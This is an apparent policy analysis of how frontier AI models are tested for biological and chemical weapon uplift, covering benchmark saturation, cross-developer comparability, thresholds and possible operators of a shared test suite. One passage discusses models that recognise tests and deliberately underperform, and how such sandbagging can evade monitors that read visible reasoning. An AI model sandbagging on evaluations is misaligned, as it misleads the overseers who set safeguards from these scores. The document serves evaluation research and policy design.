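Epoch AI suggested running detailed trials at regular intervals, perhaps every six months, instead of for every release. Hong's trial took nearly eight months, so at that pace each trial would begin before the previous one had finished. Epoch also cautioned that a laboratory trial could overstate uplift if its tasks were too easy, or understate it because a determined attacker would persist longer than a paid volunteer.

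### When cheap tests saturate

Saturation makes unresolved flags more common. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many tasks in existing biology benchmarks no longer provide useful information. Recent improvements were concentrated in difficult tasks, which they consider more relevant to real-world risk. WMDP-Bio, for example, is clearly saturated. Meta cites a group of experts who scored about 60% on part of WMDP, and the five systems in Meta's table all scored between 86% and 91% on the biology questions.

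A model can beat experts on a test that is still far from saturated. Anthropic described the Virology Capabilities Test as saturated in 2025 because Claude Opus 4 had passed the expert score. Epoch AI thought this was probably a mistake, since the best score at the time was 43.8%, which left plenty of room to distinguish better models. Testers have reason to look more closely at a model that passes the expert score, and they need a harder test once scores reach the ceiling.

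Tasks for agents can saturate too. Meta reports that four systems scored 92% to 97% on ABC-Bench's DNA design task and 92% to 99% on its robot task. In another assessment, SecureBio found that an unreleased model beat every expert score on its written tests, while results on its tasks for agents were strong but less conclusive.

In the invented budget, a completely saturated screen would flag all six capabilities, so the tester would spend 30 units and learn nothing. A deep test of one flagged capability would then find 0.095 dangerous capabilities on average, the same as a deep test of one chosen at random. The 30 units would be better spent on deep testing.

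That needn't mean using the deepest test. Suppose a harder screen uses 15 units of the budget and has 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity. The tester can screen only two capabilities, and then deep-tests a flagged one or, if neither is flagged, one of the four unscreened capabilities. This finds 0.19 dangerous capabilities on average, about as many as the old screen found before it saturated. A test of intermediate depth can therefore make up for the loss of the old screen, though it covers fewer capabilities. BioDesign Tools might be suitable, because its scores still range from 36 to 67.

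Meta already tests cybersecurity this way. It starts with Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and gives a model harder tests once it passes. Muse Spark 1.1 and GPT-5.5 had similar scores on Cybench (92.9% and 100%) but very different scores on CyScenarioBench (0.5% and 26%), which tests long attacks across several computers. Once every leading model passes the first test, testers can skip it for those models and go straight to the harder ones.

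Saturated tests remain useful for weaker models. A template policy from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, lets developers rely on low-cost benchmarks if their model scores well below both human experts and the leading models from an earlier date. The model must also be behind the frontier in general ability and have no special training on chemical or biological data, a condition that excludes most biological AI models.

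Testers also need to know how often their screens miss dangerous capabilities. They can measure this directly by deep-testing capabilities that a screen has cleared, but this is very inefficient. In the original example, about 1.7% of such tests would find a dangerous capability, compared with 5% if the screen's sensitivity were 70%. Even 100 deep tests might not be enough to tell those rates apart, and they would take 75 times the example's budget.

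It would use much less of the budget to run the screen, at 5 units per model, on models that a deep test has already found to be dangerous, and count how many it flags. But this works only if testers chose those models for deep testing for some reason other than the screen's results. If they deep-test only what the screen flags, they will confirm only dangers that it caught, and the screen will look perfect. OpenAI planned periodic deep dives to validate its automated tests, and these deep dives could avoid the problem if some of them covered models with low scores. Direct tests of the most harmful capabilities would also provide an independent check, as would another developer's deep tests if both developers had measured the same thing.

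## What must be the same for results from different developers to be comparable?

Developers who want to check one another's results first need common names for their tests. In 2024, the Frontier Model Forum published an early taxonomy of biological safety evaluations. In February of that year, Esvelt, Gopal and Jeyapragasan (2024) of SecureBio submitted their own classification to NIST, the American standards agency. They distinguished fixed question sets, open-ended questions whose answers another AI model grades, and practical tasks.

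Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, report that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited SecureBio's tests in system cards or safety policies, and that several leading developers now license them. Developers therefore already share some questions, but they can still get different scores from the same model. A standard would also have to specify the human baseline, the elicitation method, the scoring and the threshold.

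### The capability and the questions

Skill with laboratory protocols can be measured in more than one way. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, an online review of Anthropic's system card, gives separate scores for troubleshooting and understanding protocols in molecular biology. From one version of the model to the next, troubleshooting rose from 67% to 70%, while understanding fell from 80% to 77%. If one developer measured only troubleshooting and another only understanding, they would reach opposite conclusions about whether the model had improved, though both changes could easily be due to chance.

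The mix of easy and hard questions must also be the same. A model that answers 90% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones correctly would score 75% on a test with 70 easy questions and 30 hard ones, but 55% on a test with 30 easy questions and 70 hard ones. Two developers could draw these tests from the same question bank and describe them in the same words.

Scores from different versions of the same test may not be comparable. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored about 82% on version 2.0 of Terminal-Bench, which tests models on computer tasks, and Anthropic reported 92.1% on version 2.1. R&D World takes the difference as a sign of how much the test software and time limits affect scores, but the test version changed too, so it is unclear from these two scores how much each change contributed.

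### Compared with whom?

Measured uplift depends on what the comparison group could use. In Anthropic's trial of virology protocols, people averaged 11.6 critical errors with only the internet, 6.5 with Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, an entry on a personal wiki. Mythos Preview reduced errors by 63% compared with the internet alone, but by only 34% compared with the earlier model. If the threshold were a halving of errors, Mythos Preview would cross it only when compared with the internet-only group.

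Developers and researchers have chosen different baselines. Esvelt and colleagues pointed to trials that used the internet alone as the baseline, and Righetti's proposed laboratory trial would give the comparison group AI models of roughly 2023 quality. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework compares a model with the tools available in 2021.

An old, fixed baseline measures everything AI has contributed since it was set, while a recent one measures only what the latest model adds. Using a recent baseline can make a large cumulative change easy to miss. If each of five successive models reduces errors by 20% compared with the one before, users of the fifth make only about a third of the original number of errors (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). However, a fixed baseline becomes harder to re-create each year. For example, search engines now show AI-written answers, so testers have to decide whether "internet only"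 includes them.

When testers compare a model with experts, both also need similar resources. In one of Anthropic's tests, on modelling and designing RNA sequences, people had two to three hours. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* values the tokens at $50 and the people's time at $150 to $250 an hour. It estimates that the people received two to ten times the model's resources. Those prices alone suggest that the people's time was worth six to 15 times as much as the tokens, so the estimate looks cautious. If the model scored below the experts, its smaller budget could explain some of the difference.

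### Getting the best out of the model

In its *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, Meta scores repeated attempts in two ways. For hacking tasks, it counts a success if any of ten attempts works. For biology questions, it averages the results. A model that succeeds 20% of the time would score 20% under the averaging rule, but would have an 89% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

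The ten-attempt rule suits tasks where the user can tell which attempt worked, such as getting a program to run. A beginner asking why an experiment failed often can't tell a good answer from a bad one, so the average is a better guide to how much help they would get. A shared suite could report both.

Meta also tried several system prompts, which are standing instructions to a model, and reported the best result. Code World Model did best on written biology questions with no system prompt. Reporting the best result makes sense when testers want to know the limits of a model, but it rewards developers for trying more prompts. If a model's true score is 60% with each of five prompts, and chance typically moves each result by 2.5 points, the best of the five results will average about 63%. Testers can remove this bias by choosing the prompt using one set of questions and reporting its score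 on another.

Identical settings are not always fair, because settings that work well for one model can handicap another. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that scores from two models mean the same thing only if testers use the same evaluation with the same configuration. Meta instead used the settings recommended for each model, with the same limit on answer length. This approach may measure each model's real ability more accurately.

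A suite could require developers to report one score at fixed settings and another from their best effort within a stated budget. The fixed-settings score would be easier for outsiders to check, and the best-effort score would be more useful for choosing safeguards. Developers would have to describe their methods in enough detail for others to repeat them. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of the strongest results because Anthropic had used internal test software and proprietary methods.

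Safeguards can change a score even more than prompts can. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Fable 5 now blocks about 85% fewer biology requests, though it still blocks dual-use work such as virology. If the old safeguards blocked 40% of a hypothetical set of ordinary biology questions, an 85% reduction would leave 6% blocked. If the model answers 80% of unblocked questions correctly and testers count blocked ones as wrong, its score would rise from 48% to about 75% without any change in its ability.

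Safeguards already affect long-term comparisons. SecureBio combines several of its tests into a Bio Capabilities Index, and some newer models score below older ones from the same family because developers have added safeguards. Esvelt and colleagues recommended testing models both with their safeguards and after further training to remove them. They suggested that a standard might bar developers from openly releasing a model that scores below a threshold with safeguards but above it without them, a decision that requires both scores.

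### Scoring the answers

A program that marks multiple-choice questions can mark a correct answer wrong because of its format. Llama 4 Maverick and Code World Model sometimes gave answers in the wrong format, so Meta had another language model extract the intended choice. If 5% of a model's answers are in the wrong format and 80% of those are correct, marking them all wrong lowers its score by four percentage points.

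Developers also need to calculate margins of error in the same way. Suppose a model takes a 100-question test ten times and gets 60% right. Treating the 1,000 answers as independent gives a margin of about three percentage points. But if the model gives the same answers every time, the repeats add no information, and the margin is nearly ten points. A tester using the smaller margin would conclude that the model was clearly above a 55% threshold, while one using the larger margin could not tell. Meta acknowledges that its method combines uncertainty from the limited number of questions with variation between runs.

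Expert graders apply different standards. Righetti's threshold for attack plans is 7 out of 9, so a panel that marked one point more harshly than another could reject a result that the other accepted. Organisers could check for this by having every panel mark the same few harmless plans, and they would also need enough graders. The review of Mythos 5.1 says that only three experts gave feedback on how much the model helped with chemical weapons.

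### Do the developers' thresholds mean the same thing?

Most leading developers have a lower and a higher threshold, with similar names but different definitions. OpenAI's definitions below come from its 2025 framework, and Google DeepMind's from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic's come from its recent system cards and the review of Mythos 5.1, and Meta's from its May 2026 report on Code World Model.

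| Developer | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | **High:** meaningful help for novices in creating known biological or chemical threats | **Critical:** help for experts in developing a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole process without people |
| Anthropic | **CB-1:** significant help for people with basic technical training in making, obtaining and using known weapons | **CB-2:** replacing the rare expertise that a well-resourced team needs for a new weapon |
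| Meta | **CB1:** spread of medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skill | **CB2:** spread of high-impact biological weapons to highly skilled people |
| Google DeepMind | **Uplift level 1:** help for people with low to medium resources that adds to expected harm on a severe scale | None |

OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's CB-1 threshold differ mostly in wording. Both cover known weapons and similar people, since OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The two more substantial differences are that OpenAI compares the model with tools from 2021 and that Anthropic includes obtaining and using a weapon as well as making it. On a literal reading, a model that helped only with making a weapon could reach High without reaching CB-1.

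The higher thresholds differ more. An AI system that could make a known biological threat without human help might reach OpenAI's Critical threshold, but CB-2 is about new weapons. Critical and CB-2 also cover chemical weapons, whereas Meta's CB2 covers only biological ones.

Anthropic and Meta use nearly the same labels for different ideas. Anthropic separates known weapons from new ones, while Meta separates medium impact from high impact. If an AI system helped skilled people make a known virus that could cause a pandemic, that would point to Meta's CB2 but not Anthropic's CB-2. The two descriptions in Meta's report also leave out low-skilled people making high-impact weapons, the most worrying combination. Meta would presumably count that under one of its two thresholds, but a shared standard should specify which.

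Google DeepMind describes attackers by their resources and uses expected harm, which depends on both the likelihood and the severity of an attack. This definition is closer to risk than the others, but testers still have to decide what "severe" means. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, an assessment of 12 developers' policies, criticises developers for using such words without a measurable condition. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

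Even developers who agree on the numbers can reach opposite conclusions if one defines its threshold as a ratio and another as a difference. Suppose one threshold is a threefold rise in novices' success rate and the other is a rise of ten percentage points. A model that raises success from 2% to 8% crosses only the threefold threshold, while one that raises it from 20% to 40% crosses only the ten-point threshold.

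Some developers also judge a model by comparing it with those already available, as Meta did with Code World Model. According to the assessment of the 12 policies, measuring risk against competitors could weaken everyone's standards over time. If each new model is allowed to score up to three points above the best existing one, ten releases can raise the highest score by 30 points without any company breaking the rule.

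### What does "not reached" tell other developers?

In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It found only modest differences between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, and Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic thought these weaknesses limited how far the model could replace scarce experts.

Anthropic had reached the same verdict on Mythos 5 in June, but according to *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of the June system card, the judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A model can therefore be rated "not CB-2" even if Anthropic considers it quite dangerous when skilled people use it.

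The same verdict doesn't guarantee the same safeguards either. In July, Anthropic reached the same verdict on Claude Opus 5, past CB-1 but not CB-2, and gave it the same protections as the older Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5 received the expanded biological safeguards developed for Fable 5. thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* points out that Opus 5 looked marginally better than Mythos 5 on virology, and asks why Fable 5 needed stronger safeguards if Opus 5 didn't. Anthropic attributed this to Opus 5 wasting effort checking its own work and misjudging how much a task required. That could be a good reason, but another developer couldn't apply it without knowing how Anthropic measured those weaknesses.

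A threshold can also change while keeping its name. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. Verdicts from before and after the update may not be comparable. *Section 2* also notes that Anthropic's February 2026 policy puts less emphasis on passing or failing a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. An overall assessment can include evidence that a single score would miss, but it is much harder for two developers to carry out in the same way. They could still publish the scores, threshold version and safeguards alongside each verdict.

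### Why doesn't biology have clearer milestones?

SecureBio argues that the danger from AI is easier to recognise in cybersecurity than in biology. An AI system can find a weakness in software, write code to exploit it and run that code, all on a computer. Experts had also described milestones on the way to useful attacks years before Anthropic's Mythos reached a worrying level. In biology, people still have to obtain materials, use equipment and do laboratory work. SecureBio therefore expects danger to grow along a spectrum of uplift, with no clear threshold. Governments could be surprised both by what counts as dangerous and by when it appears.

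One of biology's visible milestones supports SecureBio's argument. Researchers used Evo models to design working bacteriophages, and everyone could see what they had done and still disagree about how dangerous it was.

If no natural threshold exists, developers and governments have to agree in advance on a partly arbitrary one, such as Righetti's threshold for a laboratory trial.

SecureBio's index shows that models are improving overall, but an index makes a poor threshold. An index that averages five tests rises by eight points whether four scores rise by ten points each or one score rises by 40. The second change could be far more important if that test covers the bottleneck.

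### When the same test gives a misleading score

Developers can follow identical rules and still get misleading results if one model was trained on some of the questions. For example, a model that would normally answer half of a test correctly will score 65% if 30% of the questions were in its training data and it gets all of those right. An equally capable model that wasn't trained on any of the questions will score 50%.

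Testers can look for leaks by comparing scores on public and private questions of equal difficulty, or by using material that appeared after the model's training ended. In *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, Tu (2026) took the second approach, giving language models the beginning of a little-studied protein and asking for its next amino acid (one of the units that make up a protein). Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 could predict it, but not when Tu shuffled the sequence. They could also predict amino acids in 56 proteins that first became public in August 2026 and had no close relatives among older ones.

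The models couldn't have memorised those 56 proteins, so Tu's result is good evidence of a general skill. Tu concludes that the models learned it from large numbers of protein sequences. A suite that gave protein tests only to biological AI models would miss this skill in language models, and one of these, Fable 5.2, outperformed every open protein model Tu tried. Developers who share a suite should therefore disclose whether a language model's training included biological sequences.

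A model that recognises a test may score too low. Suppose two models would normally score 70%, but one recognises half the questions as part of a test and gets only 40% of those right. It would score 55% overall, and testers would wrongly conclude that it was less capable than the other.

According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic found that this model could often tell tests from real use, even when it didn't mention the difference. A model that recognises a test may underperform on it, so Anthropic had a model check a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests for refusals or deliberate underperformance. thezvi objects that this check relies on the tested model's visible reasoning to reveal what it is doing. Finding no cases in 1,000 transcripts would suggest a rate below about 0.3% only if the checker could recognise every case.

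Testers could also train a copy of the model briefly on correct answers to similar, harmless questions. A large jump in its score would suggest that the original result understated the model's ability. All developers would have to use the same amount of training for their results to be comparable, because enough training can teach a model something new.

### Is a standard worth the cost?

A fixed suite gets out of date, but changing it makes new results harder to compare with old ones. Developers could run both versions on several models before switching. If models that scored 60% on the old test tended to score about 35% on the new one, testers could roughly convert an old threshold to the new test. They would have to run this comparison before models saturated the old test. Someone would also have to keep writing new tests, which even a single company can find difficult. The review of Mythos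 5.1 found that Anthropic hadn't introduced a new automated test for CB-2 since 28 May 2026.

Developers may also optimise for a low score on a shared dangerous-capability test, because a low score can spare them costly safeguards. A developer could remove only the tested topics from a model's training data and leave closely related ones. The model's score might then fall from 60% to 30% while its ability on the related topics stayed at 60%. Private questions on those related topics would reveal the difference.

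This can happen without any attempt to cheat. Mueller and Donoughe say that SecureBio has given developers both tests and lists of dangerous topics to filter from training data. Filtering can make models safer, and people who write good tests are well placed to advise on it. But if SecureBio left a dangerous topic out of both, the topic would stay in the training data and nobody would test for it.

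Blind spots like this are the biggest risk of sharing everything. Suppose five developers design their own suites, and each has a 30% chance of missing a particular capability. If their choices are independent, the chance that all five miss it is about 0.2% (0.3⁵). With one shared suite, that chance is 30%. The real difference is smaller because developers already use some of the same tests and consult the same few specialists. Their policies offer limited protection against blind spots, since most of the 12 developers in the assessment scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

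A shared suite would therefore work best as a minimum. Developers could run a common core of tests under common rules, then spend part of their budget on tests they choose themselves. Those extra results wouldn't be comparable at first, but a test that revealed something important could be added to the core in the next version.

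## Who could run a shared suite, and how much of it can be public?

If developers share a core set of tests, someone has to maintain it and decide who may see it. Outsiders can check a test properly only if they can read the questions, but published questions can spread dangerous knowledge and end up in the next model's training data.

Testers can publish a harmless question once they retire it, because it no longer matters whether models have seen it. A hazardous question is still hazardous after it is retired, so it has to stay private. A suite made mostly of harmless proxy tasks can therefore become more public as it ages.

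### How much can outsiders check?

WMDP-Bio is fully public, so anyone can rerun it, read the answer key and point out a bad question. But they can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or training on the questions.

Many newer tests reveal much less. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how agents' responses to risky biology requests were tested, but it includes only two of the 107 tasks. Agents refused 7% to 74% of the 61 tasks adapted from published research, depending on the model and the software around it. A developer whose model refused most of these could argue that they deserved a refusal, and the paper concedes that they are not "perfectly safe", but two examples are too few to settle the question.

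Ackerman's team shows the details of its framework only to vetted safety researchers. Those researchers can look for omissions, but they may be unable to describe a serious gap in public, and the public has to trust whoever does the vetting.

According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale AI and the US government's AI testing centre built DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions. The questions are private, mainly to stop models from learning them. Scale says the best of about 30 models got roughly 67% right, but outsiders can't check this. They also have to trust that Scale is independent, although Meta, which develops its own models, bought a 49% stake in the company in 2025.

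Classified tests are the hardest to check. A June 2026 executive order set up classified benchmarks for AI models' cyber capabilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody outside can catch a mistake, because the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026) reports that the White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August without disclosing the document or the metrics.

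Classification makes more sense for a test that draws on secret intelligence, such as information about how real plots failed. A biological suite might need a small classified part for such tests, but not for tests of ordinary laboratory troubleshooting.

| Form of release | What outsiders can check | What they have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Fully public | Questions, answers and scoring | That the model didn't train on the questions |
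| Public method, restricted questions | Categories, scoring rules and a few examples | That the questions are correct and cover the categories |
| Access for vetted testers | Everything, but only if they are vetted | That the vetting is fair and critics can speak |
| Classified | Almost nothing | Everything, including the threshold |

Audits can make a restricted test easier to trust. Suppose 30 of a suite's 300 private questions have wrong answers in the key. An auditor who checks two random questions has an 81% chance of finding no errors. If the auditor checks 30, that chance falls to about 4%. The auditor should draw the sample, because test writers would naturally pick their best questions.

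Wider access also makes leaks more likely. If eight organisations each hold the questions, and each has a 2% chance a year of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak in five years is 55%, compared with about 10% for a single holder. It is therefore safer for one organisation to hold the questions and run the tests. But sending a question to a model on a developer's servers shows it to the developer, so the organisation running the tests needs either a copy of the model on its own computers or an enforceable promise that the developer won't keep the questions.

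### Could a government body run it?

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the most money of the national institutes considered here. News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, says the government has backed it with £360 million. In autumn 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for AISI's work, which includes testing new systems and developing technical standards.

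AISI concentrates on the most serious risks from AI and doesn't deal with bias or freedom of speech, according to a UK government press release. An AISI job advertisement lists virologists, bacteriologists, behavioural scientists and software engineers on the institute's chemical and biological team. In May, a reporter watched four AISI experts try to trick a chatbot into giving instructions for making anthrax (The Star, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026).

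AISI also gets early access to important models. It was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing in April, and it published findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that AISI has no direct regulatory powers. A developer that disliked its results could stop cooperating.

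AISI is easy to confuse with the new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will be an independent non-profit. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, a reprint of the government's announcement, says the lab will first work on detecting outbreaks earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines and treatments. Hindustan Times adds a second aim, ensuring that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon, which goes beyond the government's description of the lab's initial work.

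The lab would be an awkward choice to run a shared suite, because up to two-thirds of its initial support would come from companies whose models it would have to judge. It has £100 million from the government, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million, mostly as computing, model credits and technical help. Its biologists could still advise on proxy tasks.

The American centre began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has excellent access to models. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that these three companies, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, let it test models before release. CAISI said in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, that developers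 often supplied models with reduced or no safeguards, and that it could test in classified settings.

Its funding and independence are much weaker. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, says the centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of AISI, its British counterpart. Transformer put the ratio nearer one to six because it counted a government loan that raised the American figure to about $15 million for 2026. Both comparisons imply that AISI's budget is roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

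The American centre also has no permanent head. According to Transformer, the Trump administration stopped it in June from publishing its model assessments. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Some think this could bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear that the White House could alter or bury its findings. A foreign government would probably hesitate to rely on results it couldn't read from an office with unclear reporting lines.

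The European Commission's AI Office is the only candidate with legal power over developers. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and on 29 August it sent its first binding requests for information, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports. Some of these asked about independent external evaluations. If a developer's answers are inadequate, Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the office request access to the model and evaluate it, either directly or through outside experts it appoints.

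The office is hiring outside experts on biological testing. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a tender notice, calls for risk models, thresholds and new evaluation tools that will be "private to the Commission". A group led by FAR.AI, a research non-profit, won the contract for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* says the group will also assess leading models. SecureBio will develop the biological tests, and has already won a similar contract from the American centre (SecureBio, 2026).

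### Could an industry body or a non-profit run it?

The Frontier Model Forum already helps developers agree on methods, and its members have the models and many of the specialists. But if it ran the suite, companies would be running the tests that determine how many safeguards they must pay for. The forum also has no authority over developers that haven't joined. It is better suited to drafting common rules for running the tests than to scoring the results.

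SecureBio has contracts to write tests for the American centre and the AI Office, but it licenses tests to developers too, so if it ran the suite it would have to evaluate its own customers' models. RAND has experience with both language models and biological AI models. Neither organisation can require a developer to hand over a model.

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, thinks outside organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. To get around this in cyber testing, the Federation of American Scientists suggests giving the work to federally funded research centres, which already have secure buildings and technical staff and don't depend on developers' money. RAND runs several such centres. The same arrangement could work for biology if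 the centres recruited enough biologists.

| Possible operator | Power to require testing | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | None | Money and in-house biologists | Developers can withdraw access |
| US centre (CAISSI) | None | Early access to models, often without safeguards | Small budget, unpublished results, closeness to the White House |
| EU AI Office | Yes, for general-purpose models | Can demand information and access | Relies on contractors for biology |
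| Frontier Model Forum | None | Members' models and specialists | Companies would judge themselves |
| SecureBio | None | Experience in writing tests | Developers are among its customers |
| RAND | None | Covers both kinds of model | Needs developers' cooperation |

No candidate combines legal power, biological expertise and independence from the companies. AISI looks like the best choice to run the tests, at least at first, because it already has the staff and publishes findings. The AI Office could give developers a reason to take part by accepting results from the shared suite as evidence that they had met their European duties. The Office would need to see enough of the questions to justify relying on those results.

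The American and European bodies are already building private tests and may not want to hand them over. They could agree on the same capabilities, difficulty levels and scoring rules, then each write their own questions. To check whether the tests match, they could all run them on the same few open-weight models. If one government's test gave a much higher score than the others, they could investigate why without exchanging every question. Separate questions would also limit the damage from a leak and make it less likely that all the tests miss the same problem.

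### What does the law require?

In the EU, developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must assess and reduce biological risks. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* explains that a voluntary code describes how to do this but leaves developers a lot of choice. As a result, the AI Office receives evaluations with different methods, baselines and formats, which are hard to compare. GovAI also finds that developers pay less consistent attention to versions of a model that they offer only to trusted users, even though these may carry different biological risks. (GovAI is a member of the group that won the Commission's contract, so it may help to fix the problems it describes.)

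American federal testing is voluntary. The June executive order asks developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them, and it expressly rules out compulsory licensing. Its classified benchmarks cover cyber capabilities, not biology. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, goes a little further by requiring the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with biological weapons, but it doesn't specify which tests they must use.

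Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, one of several proposals before Congress, was introduced in November 2026. It would require the NSA to review powerful models before release, including whether they could help with biological weapons. The review would last 30 days and could be extended by another 30. Hong's participants needed eight weeks in the laboratory, so a similar trial would leave too little time to recruit people and analyse the results. Reviewers would have to rely on quick tests or on trials of earlier models.

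The Frontier Act, introduced in July, would let the government license independent organisations to assess developers, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A non-profit could then have a legal role in testing, which it now lacks. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a narrower bill that would put the American centre into law. President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force must recommend how to oversee AI by early February 2027, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

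### Does the law reach open-weight and academic models?

The EU AI Act's duties on systemic risk apply to open-weight models as well as closed ones. Article 53 excuses open-source developers from some paperwork, but not if their model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold also given in ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*. Models below this threshold are mostly exempt from these duties unless the Commission designates them.

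Testers can download an open-weight model and examine it without permission. Acting on a bad result is much harder, because a regulator can tell the developer to withdraw the model but can't retrieve the copies people already have. Testing these models is therefore most useful before release, when outsiders still depend on the developer for access.

The European duties don't apply to most biological AI models. RFdiffusion used far fewer than 10²³ operations, and the European threshold is 10²⁵. Lowering the threshold wouldn't be enough, because the duties cover only general-purpose models, and a model that handles only protein structures would probably not qualify. The Act also exempts models that developers build and use solely for scientific research. California's threshold is higher, at 10²⁶ operations, so its law is even less likely to cover a university laboratory.

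This leaves the tools that RAND and its partner rated as high concern largely to voluntary testing. An operator could offer to test them for free. At two tests each, the 13 tools would need 26 tests, and their developers would have to supply little more than the model and some advice. Research funders could require such a test as a condition of grants for the most worrying projects. Requiring one for every academic model would cost much more, and most of the models tested would give no reason for concern.

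### Who pays, and who keeps the suite up to date?

Every government here could afford quick tests, but not all could afford laboratory trials. Wages alone for a trial with 860 people would cost about $2.5 million, which is a quarter of the American centre's annual $10 million but only about 3% of AISI's budget. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding* puts the European contract at just €1.8 million out of a €9 million tender, and the contract also has to cover chemical, radiological and nuclear risks.

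Splitting the cost would make the large trial affordable. If five developers and three governments divided the wages equally, each would pay about $310,000, less than the estimated wages for Hong's much smaller trial. Staff, materials and rent would add to both figures.

Developers should probably pay part of the cost, since they create the need for testing and have the most money. They could pay into a common fund several years in advance, so that no developer could cut the operator's budget to punish it for a bad result. They should contribute money rather than model credits, because the operator can't use credits to hire a virologist or rent a laboratory.

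The operator needs a permanent team to keep the suite up to date. Scale and the American centre announced their partnership in February 2025 and published DualChem 20 months later, by which time the best models could already answer two-thirds of the questions. A group that waits until a test saturates to start writing its replacement will be too late. The team needs to always have some new questions in preparation and to include some writers from outside the usual small circle. Writers who advise developers on what to remove from training data shouldn't be the only ones choosing what to test.

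More people can help with methods than with hazardous questions. The American standards agency NIST runs an AI consortium that began with more than 280 members. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* says one of the consortium's task groups will share approaches to measuring chemical and biological security. A group like that could review scoring rules and reporting formats without seeing any sensitive items.

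### Who decides which capabilities come first?

So far, whoever commissions a test has usually decided what it covers. The American government chose chemistry for its first project with Scale. The Commission plans workshops in which its staff and contractors agree on risk scenarios and thresholds before anyone builds the tests. This order is sensible because existing tests otherwise tend to determine which risks people study.

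Governments should have the final say on what to test, since they answer for public safety and may know about plots that nobody else does. Developers know their models best and should be able to propose capabilities, but not veto them. Independent biologists and forecasters could score the proposals. The people who set the thresholds shouldn't also grade the results.

The members don't need the same level of agreement for every test. Any member could be allowed to add a cheap screen, since a bad choice would mainly waste a few hours. An expensive trial should need a majority, because it uses money that could have paid for another trial. The operator could publish the ranking by broad category, with the reasons for it and any objections, and keep the details of the threat pathways private.
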